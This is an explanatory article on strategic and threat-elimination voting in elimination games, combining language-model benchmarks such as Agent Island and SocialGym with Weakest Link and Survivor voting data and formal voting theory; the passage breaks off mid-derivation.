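# Strategic voting and threat elimination in language-model elimination games

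## Elimination games and the versions that language models play

In an elimination game, the players vote one of their number out each round until only a few remain, and a final vote or contest decides which of them wins. The television shows Survivor and The Weakest Link made the form popular around 2000. Since 2025, several researchers have tested the social skill of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play elimination games against one another.

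These games are interesting mainly for the votes that players cast to remove each other. A player who wants to win has reason to consider who would be hardest to beat later, not just who is weak or unpleasant. A player may also privately promise an ally one vote and then cast another. Economists have studied such questions in the votes of human game-show contestants for two decades. Games between language models leave a fuller record than television does, because the software can save every private message and every vote, often with a written reason.

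### One round, from talk to departure

In each round, the players talk and vote by secret ballot, and one player leaves. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) includes extracts from a game among seven models that played under four-letter code names. Five of them were left by the third round.

Each player first picked another for a private exchange of messages. Then each made a speech to the whole group about why it should stay. The player called QSZX used its speech to accuse PXBB and XTFR of working together, because both had warned against the same behaviour in nearly the same words. Each player then voted to eliminate one other. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW named QSZX, QSZX named XTFR, and FDDZ named ZJLW. QSZX had the most votes and left, and the other four went on to the next round.

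The ballot is only partly secret. Players evidently learn the vote counts, since QSZX mentioned in its speech that it had received three votes the round before. But QSZX knew that one of those votes came from PXBB only because PXBB had admitted it in private. Six players voted in that earlier round, and HQKM, who was eliminated, must have received at least as many votes as QSZX, so they received three each. Agent Island breaks ties at random, so QSZX reached the third round by chance.

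In this game, the eliminated players form a jury that chooses the winner from the two finalists, so QSZX still had one vote to cast. The finalists were PXBB and XTFR, which had both voted QSZX out, and PXBB won.

### Two television shows with different endings

The jury comes from Survivor. The American version usually takes 16 to 20 contestants to a remote place and divides them into tribes, which compete in physical and mental challenges. The tribe that loses a challenge votes out one of its members. Later the tribes merge and the contestants compete individually, and whoever wins a challenge is safe from the next vote. Contestants vote by writing a name in private, and the host reads the votes aloud without revealing who wrote them. Contestants who leave late in the season become the jury, which questions the last two or three contestants and votes on which of them wins a million dollars.

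The book chapter *Survivor: Treacherous Play as a Spectator Sport* points out that a jury vote is an unusual way to settle a game with so much money at stake. Most games have a fixed rule, such as the highest score, but Survivor gives its jurors little guidance on what ought to count. They can reward clever play or punish the finalist who lied to them. According to Murphy, this puts players in a bind, because aggressive play may keep them in the game for now but turn future jurors against them.

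The Weakest Link, which the BBC first broadcast in 2000, has no jury. In the original version, nine contestants take turns answering general-knowledge questions. Each correct answer in a row raises the value of a chain, and a wrong answer breaks it. A contestant can say "bank" before hearing the next question, which moves the chain's money into a shared pot and restarts the chain from zero. When time runs out, the contestants each write down the name of the person they want to remove, then reveal their votes to everyone. If the vote is tied, the contestant with the best record in that round decides. A narrator tells viewers who answered best and worst, but the contestants have to rely on what they noticed themselves.

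In The Weakest Link, the last two contestants play one more round together for money and then compete head to head on five questions each, with sudden death if they tie. The winner takes the whole pot. A dangerous opponent is therefore someone who knows a lot, while in Survivor it is someone a jury would want to reward.

### How hidden-role games differ

Werewolf, a party game, and The Traitors, a television show, look like elimination games because players talk, vote, and send somebody out. But before the first conversation, a few players secretly learn that they are the werewolves or the Traitors, while the rest learn only that such people are among them. An innocent player's vote is therefore a guess about whether someone is secretly an enemy.

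In *SOCIALGYM*, a collection of 22 games for language models, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) define hidden-role games by the secret allegiances that players receive at the start. They can therefore mark a villager's vote as right if it names a living werewolf and wrong if it doesn't. In their six-player version, a random vote would be right about four times in ten. They class Survivor as a game of complete information because players start with nothing to hide. Private deals create secrets during play, but there is no hidden list of enemies to check a vote against, so a vote has to be judged by how it affects the voter's own chances.

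Loyalty also differs between Werewolf and elimination games. Werewolves win or lose as a team, so they have a lasting reason to protect one another. In an elimination game, players compete for themselves and only two or three reach the end, so most alliances include someone the others will have to drop. The Traitors blurs this distinction, because the innocent contestants who survive to the end share the prize and so can also gain from a smaller group.

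The distinction matters because hidden-role games are the more common test of language models. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced that Werewolf and poker were joining Game Arena, a public platform run by Kaggle with Google DeepMind where models compete. SocialGym contains six hidden-role games and only two elimination games. The two kinds of skill may well go together, since the ten models tested by He and colleagues finished in much the same order on both (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order). But that correlation only compares how well models place, so a model's record at catching werewolves is no direct evidence of whether it would vote out its strongest rival when everyone's position is visible.

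### The games built for language models

The earliest of these benchmarks, or standardised tests, is Lech Mazur's Elimination Game. *A Game of Bots*, a blog post from April 2025, compared it to language models playing Survivor. Mazur, who publishes under the name lechmazur, gives the rules in *Elimination Game Benchmark*. Eight models take seats labelled P1 to P8. Each round opens with one public statement from each model, of at most 80 words. The models then rank one another as partners for private talk, and pairs exchange three sets of messages, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words. Each model sees only the public record and its own private conversations.

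The vote is secret. After a tie, the players hear short statements and vote again. If that fails, the votes cast so far in the game break the tie, and chance decides only as a last resort. When two players are left, they make closing statements and the six eliminated players vote as a jury. Formally, the jury votes one finalist out, which makes the other the winner. A jury of six can split evenly, so this vote may also need a tie-break.

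Murphy's Agent Island (May 2026) has a similar design. Seven models play under random code names. In each round every player, in random order, picks another player for a private exchange, so everyone has at least one conversation and a popular player may have several. Public speeches come after the private talks here, so players can respond publicly to what they have just heard in private, and the others hear their case immediately before voting. Players give a written reason with every vote. After each elimination, all players, including those already eliminated, update a written memory of the game, which the jurors can draw on later. Five eliminations leave two finalists and a jury of five.

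He and colleagues included two elimination games in SocialGym. Their version of Survivor has six players, each a different model. The players discuss and vote until three are left, and the winner then depends on a jury vote. Both the eliminations and the jury follow the American television show. If all three eliminated players vote, the jury can split evenly, with one vote for each finalist.

The other game, Dead Last, is adapted from a commercial card game and has no jury. Six players talk and then vote simultaneously, and a player is eliminated only if a strict majority names that player, which at the start means four of the six votes. In the other games, two or three votes can eliminate a player if the rest are scattered, whereas elimination in Dead Last requires a larger coalition. The adaptation also drops several of the card game's penalties, including one for voters who end up outside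 the largest group. The last three players each propose a way to divide 100 points, and they get the points only if all three proposals match.

| Game | Players | Before the ballot | Who leaves | Finalists | What settles the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor (television) | Usually 16–20 | Free talk, challenges | Most votes | 2 or 3 | Jury vote |
| The Weakest Link (original version) | 9 | Quiz round | Most votes; best player of the round breaks ties | 2 | Quiz questions, winner takes the pot |
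| Elimination Game | 8 | Public statements, then private messages | Most votes; re-vote, then votes so far, then chance | 2 | Jury of 6 |
| Agent Island | 7 | Private exchanges, then public speeches | Most votes; chance breaks ties | 2 | Jury of 5 |
| SocialGym Survivor | 6 | Discussion | Most votes | 3 | Jury vote |
| SocialGym Dead Last | 6 | Discussion | Strict majority | 3 | Matching proposals to split 100 points |

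None of the four games for models reproduces the ending of The Weakest Link, and none includes a quiz or a physical challenge. Contestants on The Weakest Link can judge how strong an opponent is from the answers they have heard, and contestants on Survivor can judge from the challenges they have watched the opponent win or lose. The models can judge only from what the other players say and whatever they can work out about past votes. Seat labels and code names also hide which model is which, so a player cannot single out an opponent for its reputation.

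The stakes also differ, because language models win no money. Murphy warns that their behaviour in Agent Island may not carry over to settings where more depends on the result.

### Which models played

The three projects tested quite different generations of models. Mazur's published ranking covers 24 models, the newest from early 2025, and most of them played several hundred games. GPT-4.5 Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are at the top. SourcePulse's *elimination_game*, an entry on a site that tracks software projects, recorded a change to the code about ten months after the project began, so newer models may since have joined the list.

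Agent Island covers the most recent models. Its 999 games involve 49 models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which Mazur had also tested, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from the spring of 2026. Some models played more than 250 games and one played a single game, partly because Murphy withdrew models that kept losing, cost too much or ran unreliably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fourth of 24 in Mazur's ranking, where its variant that reasons at length before answering came second, and 28th of 49 in Murphy's. The drop suggests how quickly the field moved, though the comparison is rough because the rules differ.

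SocialGym is the most recent of the three and has the weakest players. Seven of its ten models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is small by 2026 standards. The other three are GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o came 15th in Mazur's ranking of early 2025, yet it is the second strongest player overall in SocialGym. The three Qwen3 models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that some of them can produce before they answer. The game also treats a reply that does not fit the required format as no action, so some of the missing votes are the result of formatting errors rather than strategy. SocialGym's 90 games of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last are therefore evidence about small and older models. Agent Island's ballots are better evidence about models near the 2026 frontier.

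## When it pays to vote out the strongest player

Judging those ballots requires knowing which vote would have helped the voter most. Just before the final, that is usually a vote against the strongest opponent. Earlier in the game, a voter who targets the strongest opponent can lose part of the prize, an ally, or its own place in the game.

### Sincere votes, strategic votes and threats

In *Sequential Elimination Voting Games*, Pavloff, Cazenave and Lang (2022) call an elimination sincere if the voter removes the remaining candidate it likes least. In an elimination game the candidates are the players, so a sincere vote goes against whoever the voter thinks least deserves to stay. A strategic vote goes against the player whose departure would most improve the voter's own chance of winning, though this is often the same player.

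Sincere and strategic votes may have differed in the Agent Island game described earlier. Its last three players were XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW. XTFR voted against ZJLW and, according to the log that Murphy published, later told the jury it did so because ZJLW's speech had been slightly less "operational" than PXBB's. If that was the real reason, the vote was sincere. XTFR kept the player who had argued better, then had to argue against that player before the jury, and lost. A strategic voter would have considered which of the two was easier to beat. But XTFR was asking jurors for their votes when it gave this explanation, so it may have chosen a reason that would sound principled rather than selfish.

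Vote totals alone can sometimes reveal strategic voting. The International Olympic Committee chooses host cities by eliminating the last-placed city in each round. Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012), in *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, point out that New York's total fell from 19 votes to 16 between the first two rounds of the contest for the 2012 Games. Members who always vote for their favourite remaining city never abandon one that is still in the race, so some members must not have voted this way.

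A threat is an opponent whose survival lowers your own chance of winning. To calculate that chance, take each possible final opponent, multiply the probability of meeting that player in the final by the probability of beating them there, and add up the results. An opponent can therefore hurt you by being hard to beat in the final or by stopping you from getting there. It helps to separate three kinds of threat:

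- A contest threat is likely to win the final contest, such as the quiz in The Weakest Link.
- A jury threat is likely to win the jury's votes.
- A voting threat can direct other players' ballots now.

The most knowledgeable player, the best-liked player and the player who controls the most votes can be three different people. Suppose six players remain: you, Quinn, Jude, Vera, and two friends of Vera's who vote as she suggests. Quinn knows the most, the eliminated players like Jude best, and Vera stands out in neither way. You would beat Quinn 30% of the time in a quiz and 60% of the time in front of a jury, while your odds against Jude are 60% in a quiz and 30% in front of a jury. Quinn is therefore the more dangerous finalist in The Weakest Link, and Jude is in Survivor. But Vera controls three of the six votes in this round. If she has picked you, you will be eliminated before the final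 unless both Quinn and Jude vote with you, and even then you would only force a tie.

One vote in the Agent Island log is clearly aimed at a voting threat. In the third round, FDDZ voted against ZJLW, calling it the "connective tissue" of a group that was attacking FDDZ's ally QSZX. FDDZ's reasoning did not mention how ZJLW would do in front of a jury. QSZX was eliminated anyway, and in the next round XTFR and PXBB both voted against FDDZ, which was eliminated too.

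### How a growing prize changes the answer

Consider the last vote before a two-player final with a prize of 100. You would beat B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.4. It pays to vote out C, because your expected winnings are 70 against B and only 40 against C.

One round earlier, a fourth player, D, is still in the game. For simplicity, this example assumes that D is certain to leave before the final and you are certain to reach it, so you will face either B or C. If C leaves now, you will face B for a prize of 100, which is worth 70 to you. If D leaves instead, C plays one more round and raises the prize to 160, perhaps by answering questions the others would have missed.

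Let q be the chance that C still leaves before the final. You then meet B with probability q and C with probability 1 − q, so your chance of winning is 0.7q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.3q. Keeping C pays when

160(0.4 + 0.3q) > 70,

which is true when q is greater than 0.125. A little more than one chance in eight of getting rid of C later is enough to justify keeping C now.

The threshold depends heavily on how much C adds to the prize. If C raised the prize to only 110, q would have to be above 0.79. If C raised it above 175, keeping C would pay even if you were certain to meet C in the final.

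At the last vote there is no later chance to remove C, so q is zero. C might still add to the prize after that vote, because the last two contestants in the original Weakest Link play one more round together for money. But even if C again raised the prize from 100 to 160, a final against C would be worth 64 to you, compared with 70 for a final against B. Your best vote has moved from the weak D to the strong C in a single round, even though the players and numbers are the same. This incentive reversal is the point at which removing a strong opponent becomes more profitable than removing a weak one.

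Davies and colleagues describe the same dilemma in The Weakest Link, where weak players shrink the jackpot but strong players are more likely to win it. Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, recommends voting against the weakest players in the first several rounds and against the strongest when three remain. In Ganzfried's experience of watching the show, contestants often fail to do this. The rule is reasonable, but the best time to switch can come sooner. If C raised the prize to only 110 and had an even chance of leaving later, keeping C would be worth 60.5, and it would be better to remove C while four players remain.

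### What the other two voters will do

The example assumes that your ballot alone decides who leaves. But with three players left, B and C vote too, and Ganzfried models this situation.

Let b be your chance of beating B in the final and c your chance of beating C, where C is the stronger player, so b > c. B votes against you with probability u and otherwise against C. C votes against you with probability v and otherwise against B. If each player receives one vote, each leaves with probability 1/3, so your chance of winning is (b + c)/3.

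| B votes against | C votes against | Your chance of winning if you vote against B | Your chance of winning if you vote against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | You | 0 | 0 |
| You | B | c | (b + c)/3 |
| C | You | (b + c)/3 | b |
| C | B | c | b |

Ganzfried's published condition for voting against B, the weaker player, is

2uc + vc + 3uvb ≥ 2vb + ub + 3uvc,

which is the same as

u(1 − v)(2c − b) ≥ v(1 − u)(2b − c).

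The left-hand side covers the case where B votes against you and C votes against B. If you also vote against B, B is eliminated and you face C, the stronger player, in the final. If you vote against C, the vote is tied and you may be eliminated. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.4, your chance of winning is 0.4 if you vote against B and about 0.37 if you vote against C. Ganzfried describes such a case, in which B wrongly believes that you are the strongest player, and considers a vote against B clearly optimal. That is true only if 2c is greater than b. If c were 0.3, voting against C would be better.

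The published condition has a more serious problem, because Ganzfried treats the last row of the table as irrelevant. In that row B and C vote against each other, and your ballot decides which of them leaves. Including it changes the condition to

u(1 − v)(2c − b) ≥ v(1 − u)(2b − c) + 3(1 − u)(1 − v)(b − c).

The extra term can reverse the advice. Suppose that C is certain to vote against B, and that B is equally likely to vote against you or C. Under the published condition, you should vote against B, which gives you a 0.4 chance of winning. If you vote against C instead, half the time there is a tie and your chance is 0.37, and half the time C leaves and your chance against B is 0.7, for an average of 0.53. With the extra term included, voting against B makes sense only if you are at least 90% sure that B is voting against you.

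So the case for removing the strongest player when three remain is firmer than in the published model. Ganzfried assumes random tie-breaks only to simplify the analysis; on the television show, the best player of the round decides a tie. Agent Island does break ties at random in its last elimination, so the corrected condition applies there directly, with b and c as your chances of winning over the jury.

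### Reasoning back from the final

B and C vote for their own reasons, which you can often work out by backward induction. You start with the last decision in the game, determine what each player would do there, and treat that result as known when you consider the decision before it.

Suppose that, among the same three players, C would beat B with probability 0.8. C has only a 0.6 chance against you, so C votes against you. B has a 0.3 chance against you and a 0.2 chance against C, so B votes against C. You also vote against C, who leaves by two votes to one. When all three players agree on who is strongest and vote strategically, the strongest is always voted out. In the earlier decision about the growing prize, if you expect B to vote this way, q is close to 1 and you can safely keep C for another round.

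Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2007), in *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, apply this kind of reasoning to elections. In what they call weakest link voting, each voter names one candidate to keep, and the candidate with the fewest votes leaves. The voters then vote again on the rest.

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | Z | W |
| 2 | Z | X | Y | W |
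| 3 | W | X | Z | Y |

X would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, which makes X the Condorcet winner. But X is nobody's first choice, so if everyone votes sincerely, X gets no votes in the first round and is eliminated.

Strategic voters reason backward from the final pair. In that round, Z would beat either Y or W, and Y would beat W. If X had been eliminated and Y, Z and W remained, voters 2 and 3 would keep Z, because Y would win if Z were eliminated. Every voter can therefore see in the first round that eliminating X would make Z the winner. Voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Z, so both vote to keep X. For the same reason, X survives the next round and wins.

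Bag and colleagues generalize this result, proving that under a broad family of rules that remove one candidate per round, strategic voters elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Otherwise, the winner comes from the top cycle, the candidates who each beat every other candidate directly or through a chain of majority victories. The proofs assume that voters know one another's preferences and that their ballots depend only on who is still in the race, not on how earlier votes went. Most familiar single-round elections don't guarantee this outcome, because voters can get stuck supporting the wrong candidates and have no later round in which to switch.

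Pavloff and colleagues study a simpler procedure, in which voters take turns and each removes one candidate. In one of their examples, voter 1 ranks four candidates K, L, M, N from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them M, L, K, N, and voter 3 ranks them M, K, N, L. If the voters are sincere, each in turn removes the remaining candidate they rank lowest. They remove N, K and L, and M wins. A strategic voter 1 removes M instead. Voter 2 then removes N, voter 3 removes L, and voter 1's favourite, K, wins.

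In the simplest form of threat elimination, shown here, Voter 1 uses its only removal on the candidate that both other voters like best. It can leave N for another voter to remove. The general theorem is that strategic voters produce the same winner as sincere voters acting in reverse order. The last voter will remove its least favourite candidate if that candidate is still there, so no earlier voter needs to remove it.

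Unlike voters in these models, players in elimination games vote against someone, so Davies and colleagues class both Survivor and The Weakest Link as repeated veto votes. Bag and colleagues single out voting against candidates as the one familiar method that fails the condition behind their theorem, which is that a majority must be able to protect a candidate reliably. Supporters can protect a candidate by all voting for them, but when ballots are against candidates, the supporters have to agree on another target. Suppose four of seven players want to save one of their own, and the other three vote against that player. If the four split their ballots two, one and one among their opponents, the player they wanted to save leaves with three votes. A shared target is a large part of what a voting bloc provides.

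The voters in an elimination game are also candidates who each want to win, and the electorate shrinks every round until the eliminated players return as a jury. Bag and colleagues treat voters and candidates as separate groups. Their proof that weakest link voting has the kind of equilibrium they study also assumes at least 2k − 1 voters for k candidates, whereas an elimination game starts with equal numbers. Their work helps us reason about these games, but it doesn't predict who will win them.

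A strategic vote can also be hard to compute. Davies and colleagues study a related rule, in which voters rank the candidates once and the count then removes candidates one by one. They prove that finding a ranking that makes a chosen candidate win is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case as the number of candidates grows. But they cite an earlier result that the problem is manageable when the number of candidates has a fixed limit. With seven or eight players, guessing how the others will vote is probably the harder problem.

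### When removing the strongest player is a mistake

A strong opponent can protect you by drawing votes that would otherwise go to you. In this version of the four-player example, the prize is fixed and you are no longer certain to reach the final. You would beat D with probability 0.9, and B would beat D with probability 0.8.

If D leaves now, you, B and C remain. As before, you and B remove C, and you have a 0.7 chance in the final. If C leaves now, you, B and D remain, and you are the strongest. B would much rather meet D than you in the final. D has a 0.1 chance against you and a 0.2 chance against B, so D wants you gone too. Both vote against you, and your chance of winning drops to zero.

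This depends on the other players voting strategically and agreeing about who is strong. If B and D instead voted against whoever seemed weakest, you could remove C without becoming the next target. A player facing strategic opponents therefore has an incentive to look weaker than it is.

If C is a strong ally, removing C also removes a ballot that was protecting you. Suppose you would face C in the final if you kept the alliance, with a 0.4 chance of winning, and B if you broke it, with a 0.7 chance. Breaking the alliance might also lower your chance of reaching the final. Removing C improves your overall chance of winning only if you keep more than four sevenths (about 57%) of your earlier chance of reaching the final. That may be too much to expect with several rounds left and a rival group seeking a majority. Just before the final, you no longer need C's ballot for protection, so this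 drawback no longer applies.

In games with a jury, a vote can also turn the eliminated player against you. If each member of a five-player jury, like Agent Island's, independently prefers you to B with probability 0.6, your chance of getting the three votes you need is 0.68. If you vote C out and C is certain to vote against you in revenge, you need three of the other four jurors, and your chance falls to 0.48. If C's departure also turns one of C's friends on the jury against you, you need all three remaining jurors, and your chance falls to 0.22.

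Suppose your chance in a final against C is 0.4, as before. Removing C is still better if you lose one juror's vote by doing so, but not if you lose two. This assumes that B, who would join the jury if voted out instead of C, would not hold a grudge, and that the jurors don't blame your fellow finalist for the same elimination. In the Agent Island game, both finalists had voted against QSZX and later against ZJLW, so neither juror could punish one finalist for that vote without rewarding the other, who had also cast it.

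### Games without a shared pot

On television, contestants have a practical reason to remove weak players first. In The Weakest Link, a weak player adds little to the pot, and early in Survivor, a strong teammate helps keep the tribe safe from a vote.

None of the four games for language models has either feature. Three of them end with a jury (lechmazur's Elimination Game, Agent Island and SocialGym's Survivor), and nothing a strong player does during these games increases what the winner receives. Dead Last, the other game from He and colleagues, ends with points to share, but strong players cannot add to the total. The final split gives players a reason to keep someone who will agree to a division, but that person need not be strong.

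In the worked example, if the prize stays at 100, keeping C is worth 100(0.4 + 0.3q), or 40 + 30q, which can never exceed the 70 you get by removing C at once. Waiting lowers your expected prize by 30(1 − q). If C has a 90% chance of leaving later anyway, the loss is only 3, and an ally's ballot or a useful shield could easily be worth more. At the last vote, the loss is the full 30. A model in one of these games may therefore have good reason to leave a strong opponent alone for a while, but a growing prize cannot be that reason.

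Even so, before anyone in the Agent Island game had given a speech, two players, XTFR and ZJLW, agreed not to vote against each other and to vote together against whoever spoke least convincingly. Both voted against WGWF, which was the first to leave. Removing WGWF did not increase a shared prize, and a poor speaker would have been an easy opponent to face before a jury. But the agreement gave two players who knew nothing about the others a common target that few were likely to defend.

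## How human contestants vote

On The Weakest Link, contestants mostly vote against weak players early in the game, while strong players are still adding to the prize. They are much slower to vote against the strongest player than they should be according to the theory. At the last vote before the final, British contestants removed the strongest of the remaining three in 24 of 100 episodes, compared with about 33 expected by chance.

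Most of this research began as a test for discrimination. Employers' reasons for hiring someone are hard to observe, but a researcher watching *The Weakest Link* hears the same answers as the contestants and then sees every vote. Levitt (2003), in *Testing Theories of Discrimination*, used 25 prime-time and 136 daytime episodes of the American version, with 1,016 contestants and 3,273 votes. Antonovics, Arcidiacono and Walsh (2005), in *Games and Discrimination*, independently recorded 28 weekly and 75 daily episodes. The weekly American show starts with eight contestants and the daily one with six. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy (2009), in *Coordination, Focal Points and Voting in Strategic Situations*, transcribed 100 BBC episodes from 2005, with 900 contestants and 4,200 votes. Février and Linnemer (2002), in *Strengths of the "Weakest Link"?*, watched all 36 episodes broadcast in France in the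 summer of 2001.

Contestants played for real money, but winnings varied widely. The median American winner took home about $80,000 in prime time and $10,000 in the daytime, the average British winner about £2,300, and the average French winner about 29,000 francs (roughly €4,500).

### Early agreement on the weakest player

In the first round of the daily American show, the weakest player left more than half the time and the strongest only 4% of the time. British contestants agreed on a target even more clearly. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy ranked contestants by their share of correct answers so far, giving more weight to the harder late rounds. They also counted the episodes in which one player received at least three more votes than anyone else. No single voter can change the result of such a vote by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing their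 own choice alone.

| Vote | Players left | Episodes with a three-vote lead | Of these, against the lowest-ranked player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 73 | 66 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 7 | 42 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 45 | 29 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 12 |

Any player could be the target in such an equilibrium, yet contestants settled on the weakest in the first round without discussing their votes. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy explain this with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option so prominent that everyone expects the others to choose it. The weakest player stands out because the show's title refers to that player and the host keeps urging contestants to vote them off.

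Part of the decline in the table occurs because a three-vote lead is harder to reach in a smaller group. With nine players, four votes can be enough, but with five players, all four of the others have to agree. This does not explain why the weakest player was targeted less often in votes with such a lead, from 90% in the first round to 63% in the fifth, because random voting would have hit that player more often as the group shrank.

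### Ability matters less in later rounds

To separate ability from other influences, Antonovics and colleagues used a conditional logit model. It gives each opponent j a score based on characteristics such as the share of questions answered correctly, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i votes against j) = exp(β·x<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(β·x<sub>ik</sub>)

Here x<sub>ij</sub> lists the characteristics of opponent j as they relate to voter i, and the sum covers all of i's opponents. The researchers estimated the weights, β, separately for each round. A negative weight on correct answers means good players attract fewer votes.

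In the first round of the daily show, this weight was −2.67 for female voters and −2.02 for male voters. If two opponents differed only in that one had answered every question correctly and the other only half, a woman was about 3.8 times as likely to vote against the second, and a man 2.7 times. By the last vote, the weight had shrunk to about −0.8 for both sexes, which lowered the ratio to about 1.5, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

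At the last vote of the weekly show, the weight turned positive (1.2 for women and 1.5 for men), which is what threat elimination would produce. But with only 81 votes, the standard errors were at least as large as the estimates. The model also has a separate term for being the weakest player of the round, and at this vote being the weakest made a player significantly more likely to be targeted. Antonovics and colleagues conclude that the strongest player was not more likely to leave than the weakest at any stage.

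The British votes changed in a similar way. In the first round, each step down the ranking nearly doubled the odds of receiving a given contestant's vote. At the last vote, each step raised the odds by only 22%. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy's model included seven factors, among them rank, gender and past votes, but by the end it predicted votes only slightly better than guessing.

In France, the influence of ability did not fade in this way. Février and Linnemer modelled who left rather than each individual vote, and the weight on correct answers was −5.1 in the first round and still −3.5 at the last vote. Some of the difference between the countries may come from how ability was measured. The French result concerns answers in the round just played, and earlier rounds had almost no influence on who left, while the British ranking covers the whole game. A contestant with an excellent record and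 one bad round therefore looks weak by the French measure but may look strong by the British one. The players the French contestants removed at the last vote had done badly in that round, but over the first six rounds they had on average done better than the finalist who went on to lose.

Levitt also examined whether votes against particular groups changed during the game. Contestants who dislike a group should vote against its members throughout, while those who merely believe the group is less able should vote against its members early and spare them at the end, when a weak opponent is useful. Contestants aged fifty or over received extra votes throughout. Hispanic contestants received extra votes early and significantly fewer at the last vote, which suggests that some voters wanted an opponent they thought they could beat. But the Hispanic category, which also included a few people from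 other small groups, made up only 2.2% of the sample, or about 22 people, and even fewer reached the last vote.

### The last vote before the final

With three players left, each has only two possible targets. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy published how often each combination of the three contestants' votes occurred across the 100 episodes.

| Voter | Against the strongest | Against the second | Against the weakest |
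|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest player | – | 48 | 52 |
| Second player | 38 | – | 62 |
| Weakest player | 42 | 58 | – |

Both of the weaker players usually did not vote against the strongest, whereas strategic voters who agreed on who was strongest would always have removed that player. After tie-breaks, the strongest player left 24 times, the second strongest 37 times and the weakest 39 times. In France, the best player of the round left at this stage in 5 of 36 episodes and the worst in 21.

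The second-ranked player's choice is the hardest to explain. This contestant voted out the weakest player 62% of the time, despite having only a 23% chance of beating the strongest player and winning the prize when the weakest left. If the contestant had an even chance against the weakest player, keeping the strongest would have been worthwhile only if it more than doubled the final prize.

Antonovics and colleagues doubt Levitt's assumption that the incentive reverses before the final, because the finalists can still add to the prize. The French data allow a rough check of how much the choice of opponent changes the prize. Février and Linnemer sorted finalists into strong and weak players and estimated how much each kind of pair added. If a strong and a weak finalist together add 1 unit, two strong finalists add 2.38 and two weak ones add 0.55. The pot already holds 8.45 units. A strong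 player who keeps a strong opponent instead of a weak one therefore raises the total from 9.45 to 10.83 units (15%). A weak player who keeps a strong opponent instead of a weak one raises it from 9.00 to 9.45 (5%).

These gains have to make up for a lower chance of winning. Février and Linnemer put a weak player's chance of beating a strong one at 0.14, although the payoffs they report later match 0.40.

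| Expected winnings, in the same units | Final against a weak player | Final against a strong player |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player, if the weak beat the strong 14% of the time | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Strong player, if they do so 40% of the time | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Weak player, if the weak beat the strong 14% of the time | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Weak player, if they do so 40% of the time | 4.5 | 3.8 |

In every row, a player does better with a weak opponent, though with the higher figure a strong player gains only about 5% from having one. So Levitt was probably right that the incentive had reversed by the last vote, at least in France, and Antonovics and colleagues were right that contestants did not reverse their behaviour in response.

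Pogrebna and Blavatskyy offer another explanation of the British votes. The last vote has four Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In three of them, two players vote against the third, and none of these three could account for more than 37% of the episodes. In the fourth, all three players choose their targets at random, with set probabilities. This mixed equilibrium could account for 56% of the episodes if contestants tend to overrate small chances of a large prize, as people often do in laboratory experiments. For example, a second-ranked player might overrate a 23% chance of beating the strongest.

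The evidence that contestants deliberately randomize their votes is weak. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy chose the parameters that made the equilibrium fit as many episodes as possible, and it still left 44% of episodes unexplained. A mixture of contestants, some following the host's advice and others voting against the biggest threat, would also look random. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy also mention that the second-ranked player may worry about looking bad on national television.

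### The risk of attacking the strongest player

The show's tie-break, which leaves the decision to the best player of the round (the "strongest link"), also protects the strongest player.

Février and Linnemer give an example with one strong player, A, who is the strongest link, and two weak players, B and C, who would both prefer to get rid of A. Suppose B and C each expect the other to vote against them, and A votes against one of them at random. If B votes against C, B has an even chance of surviving. If B votes against A instead, B leaves whichever way A votes. B has two votes if A chose B. If A chose C, each player has one vote, and A can break the tie by removing B in retaliation. Voting A out works only if both B and C vote against A, and they cannot discuss it before they vote.

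This gives even a purely selfish contestant a reason to spare the strongest player. The protection would disappear in a game that breaks ties at random, as Agent Island does, because A could no longer punish a failed attack. Players who can talk privately before the vote can also agree to attack together.

### Whether strong players should hide their strength

If the others will vote out the strongest player before the final, nobody should want to look like the strongest. Février and Linnemer take this argument to its extreme. It implies that contestants should answer badly in the late rounds and, because voters can also remember earlier rounds, from the start, in which case the winner would receive nothing.

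Février and Linnemer test the logic with a simplified game. Each of three players is privately either strong or weak, and each answers one question in front of the others. They vote one player out, and the last two add to the prize and then compete for it. In what Février and Linnemer call the mute equilibrium, which always exists, nobody gives a correct answer because the others would vote out anyone who did. In the truthful equilibrium, everyone answers as well as they can and the others vote out whoever got the answer wrong.

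The truthful equilibrium requires a condition that comes from the case where you and B answer correctly and C answers wrongly. B votes against C, and C votes against you or B at random. Let G(x) be your expected winnings in a final against someone you believe to be weak with probability x. This probability is r for a player who answered correctly and a higher value, w, for one who answered wrongly.

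- If you vote against C, C leaves and you face B, which is worth G(r).
- If you vote against B, half the time C does too, and you face C, which is worth G(w). The other half of the time there is a three-way tie. You and B answered equally well, so each of you has an even chance of being the strongest link and removing the other. In total, this vote is worth ½G(w) + ¼G(w), or ¾G(w).

Voting against the weak player therefore pays when

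G(r) ≥ ¾G(w).

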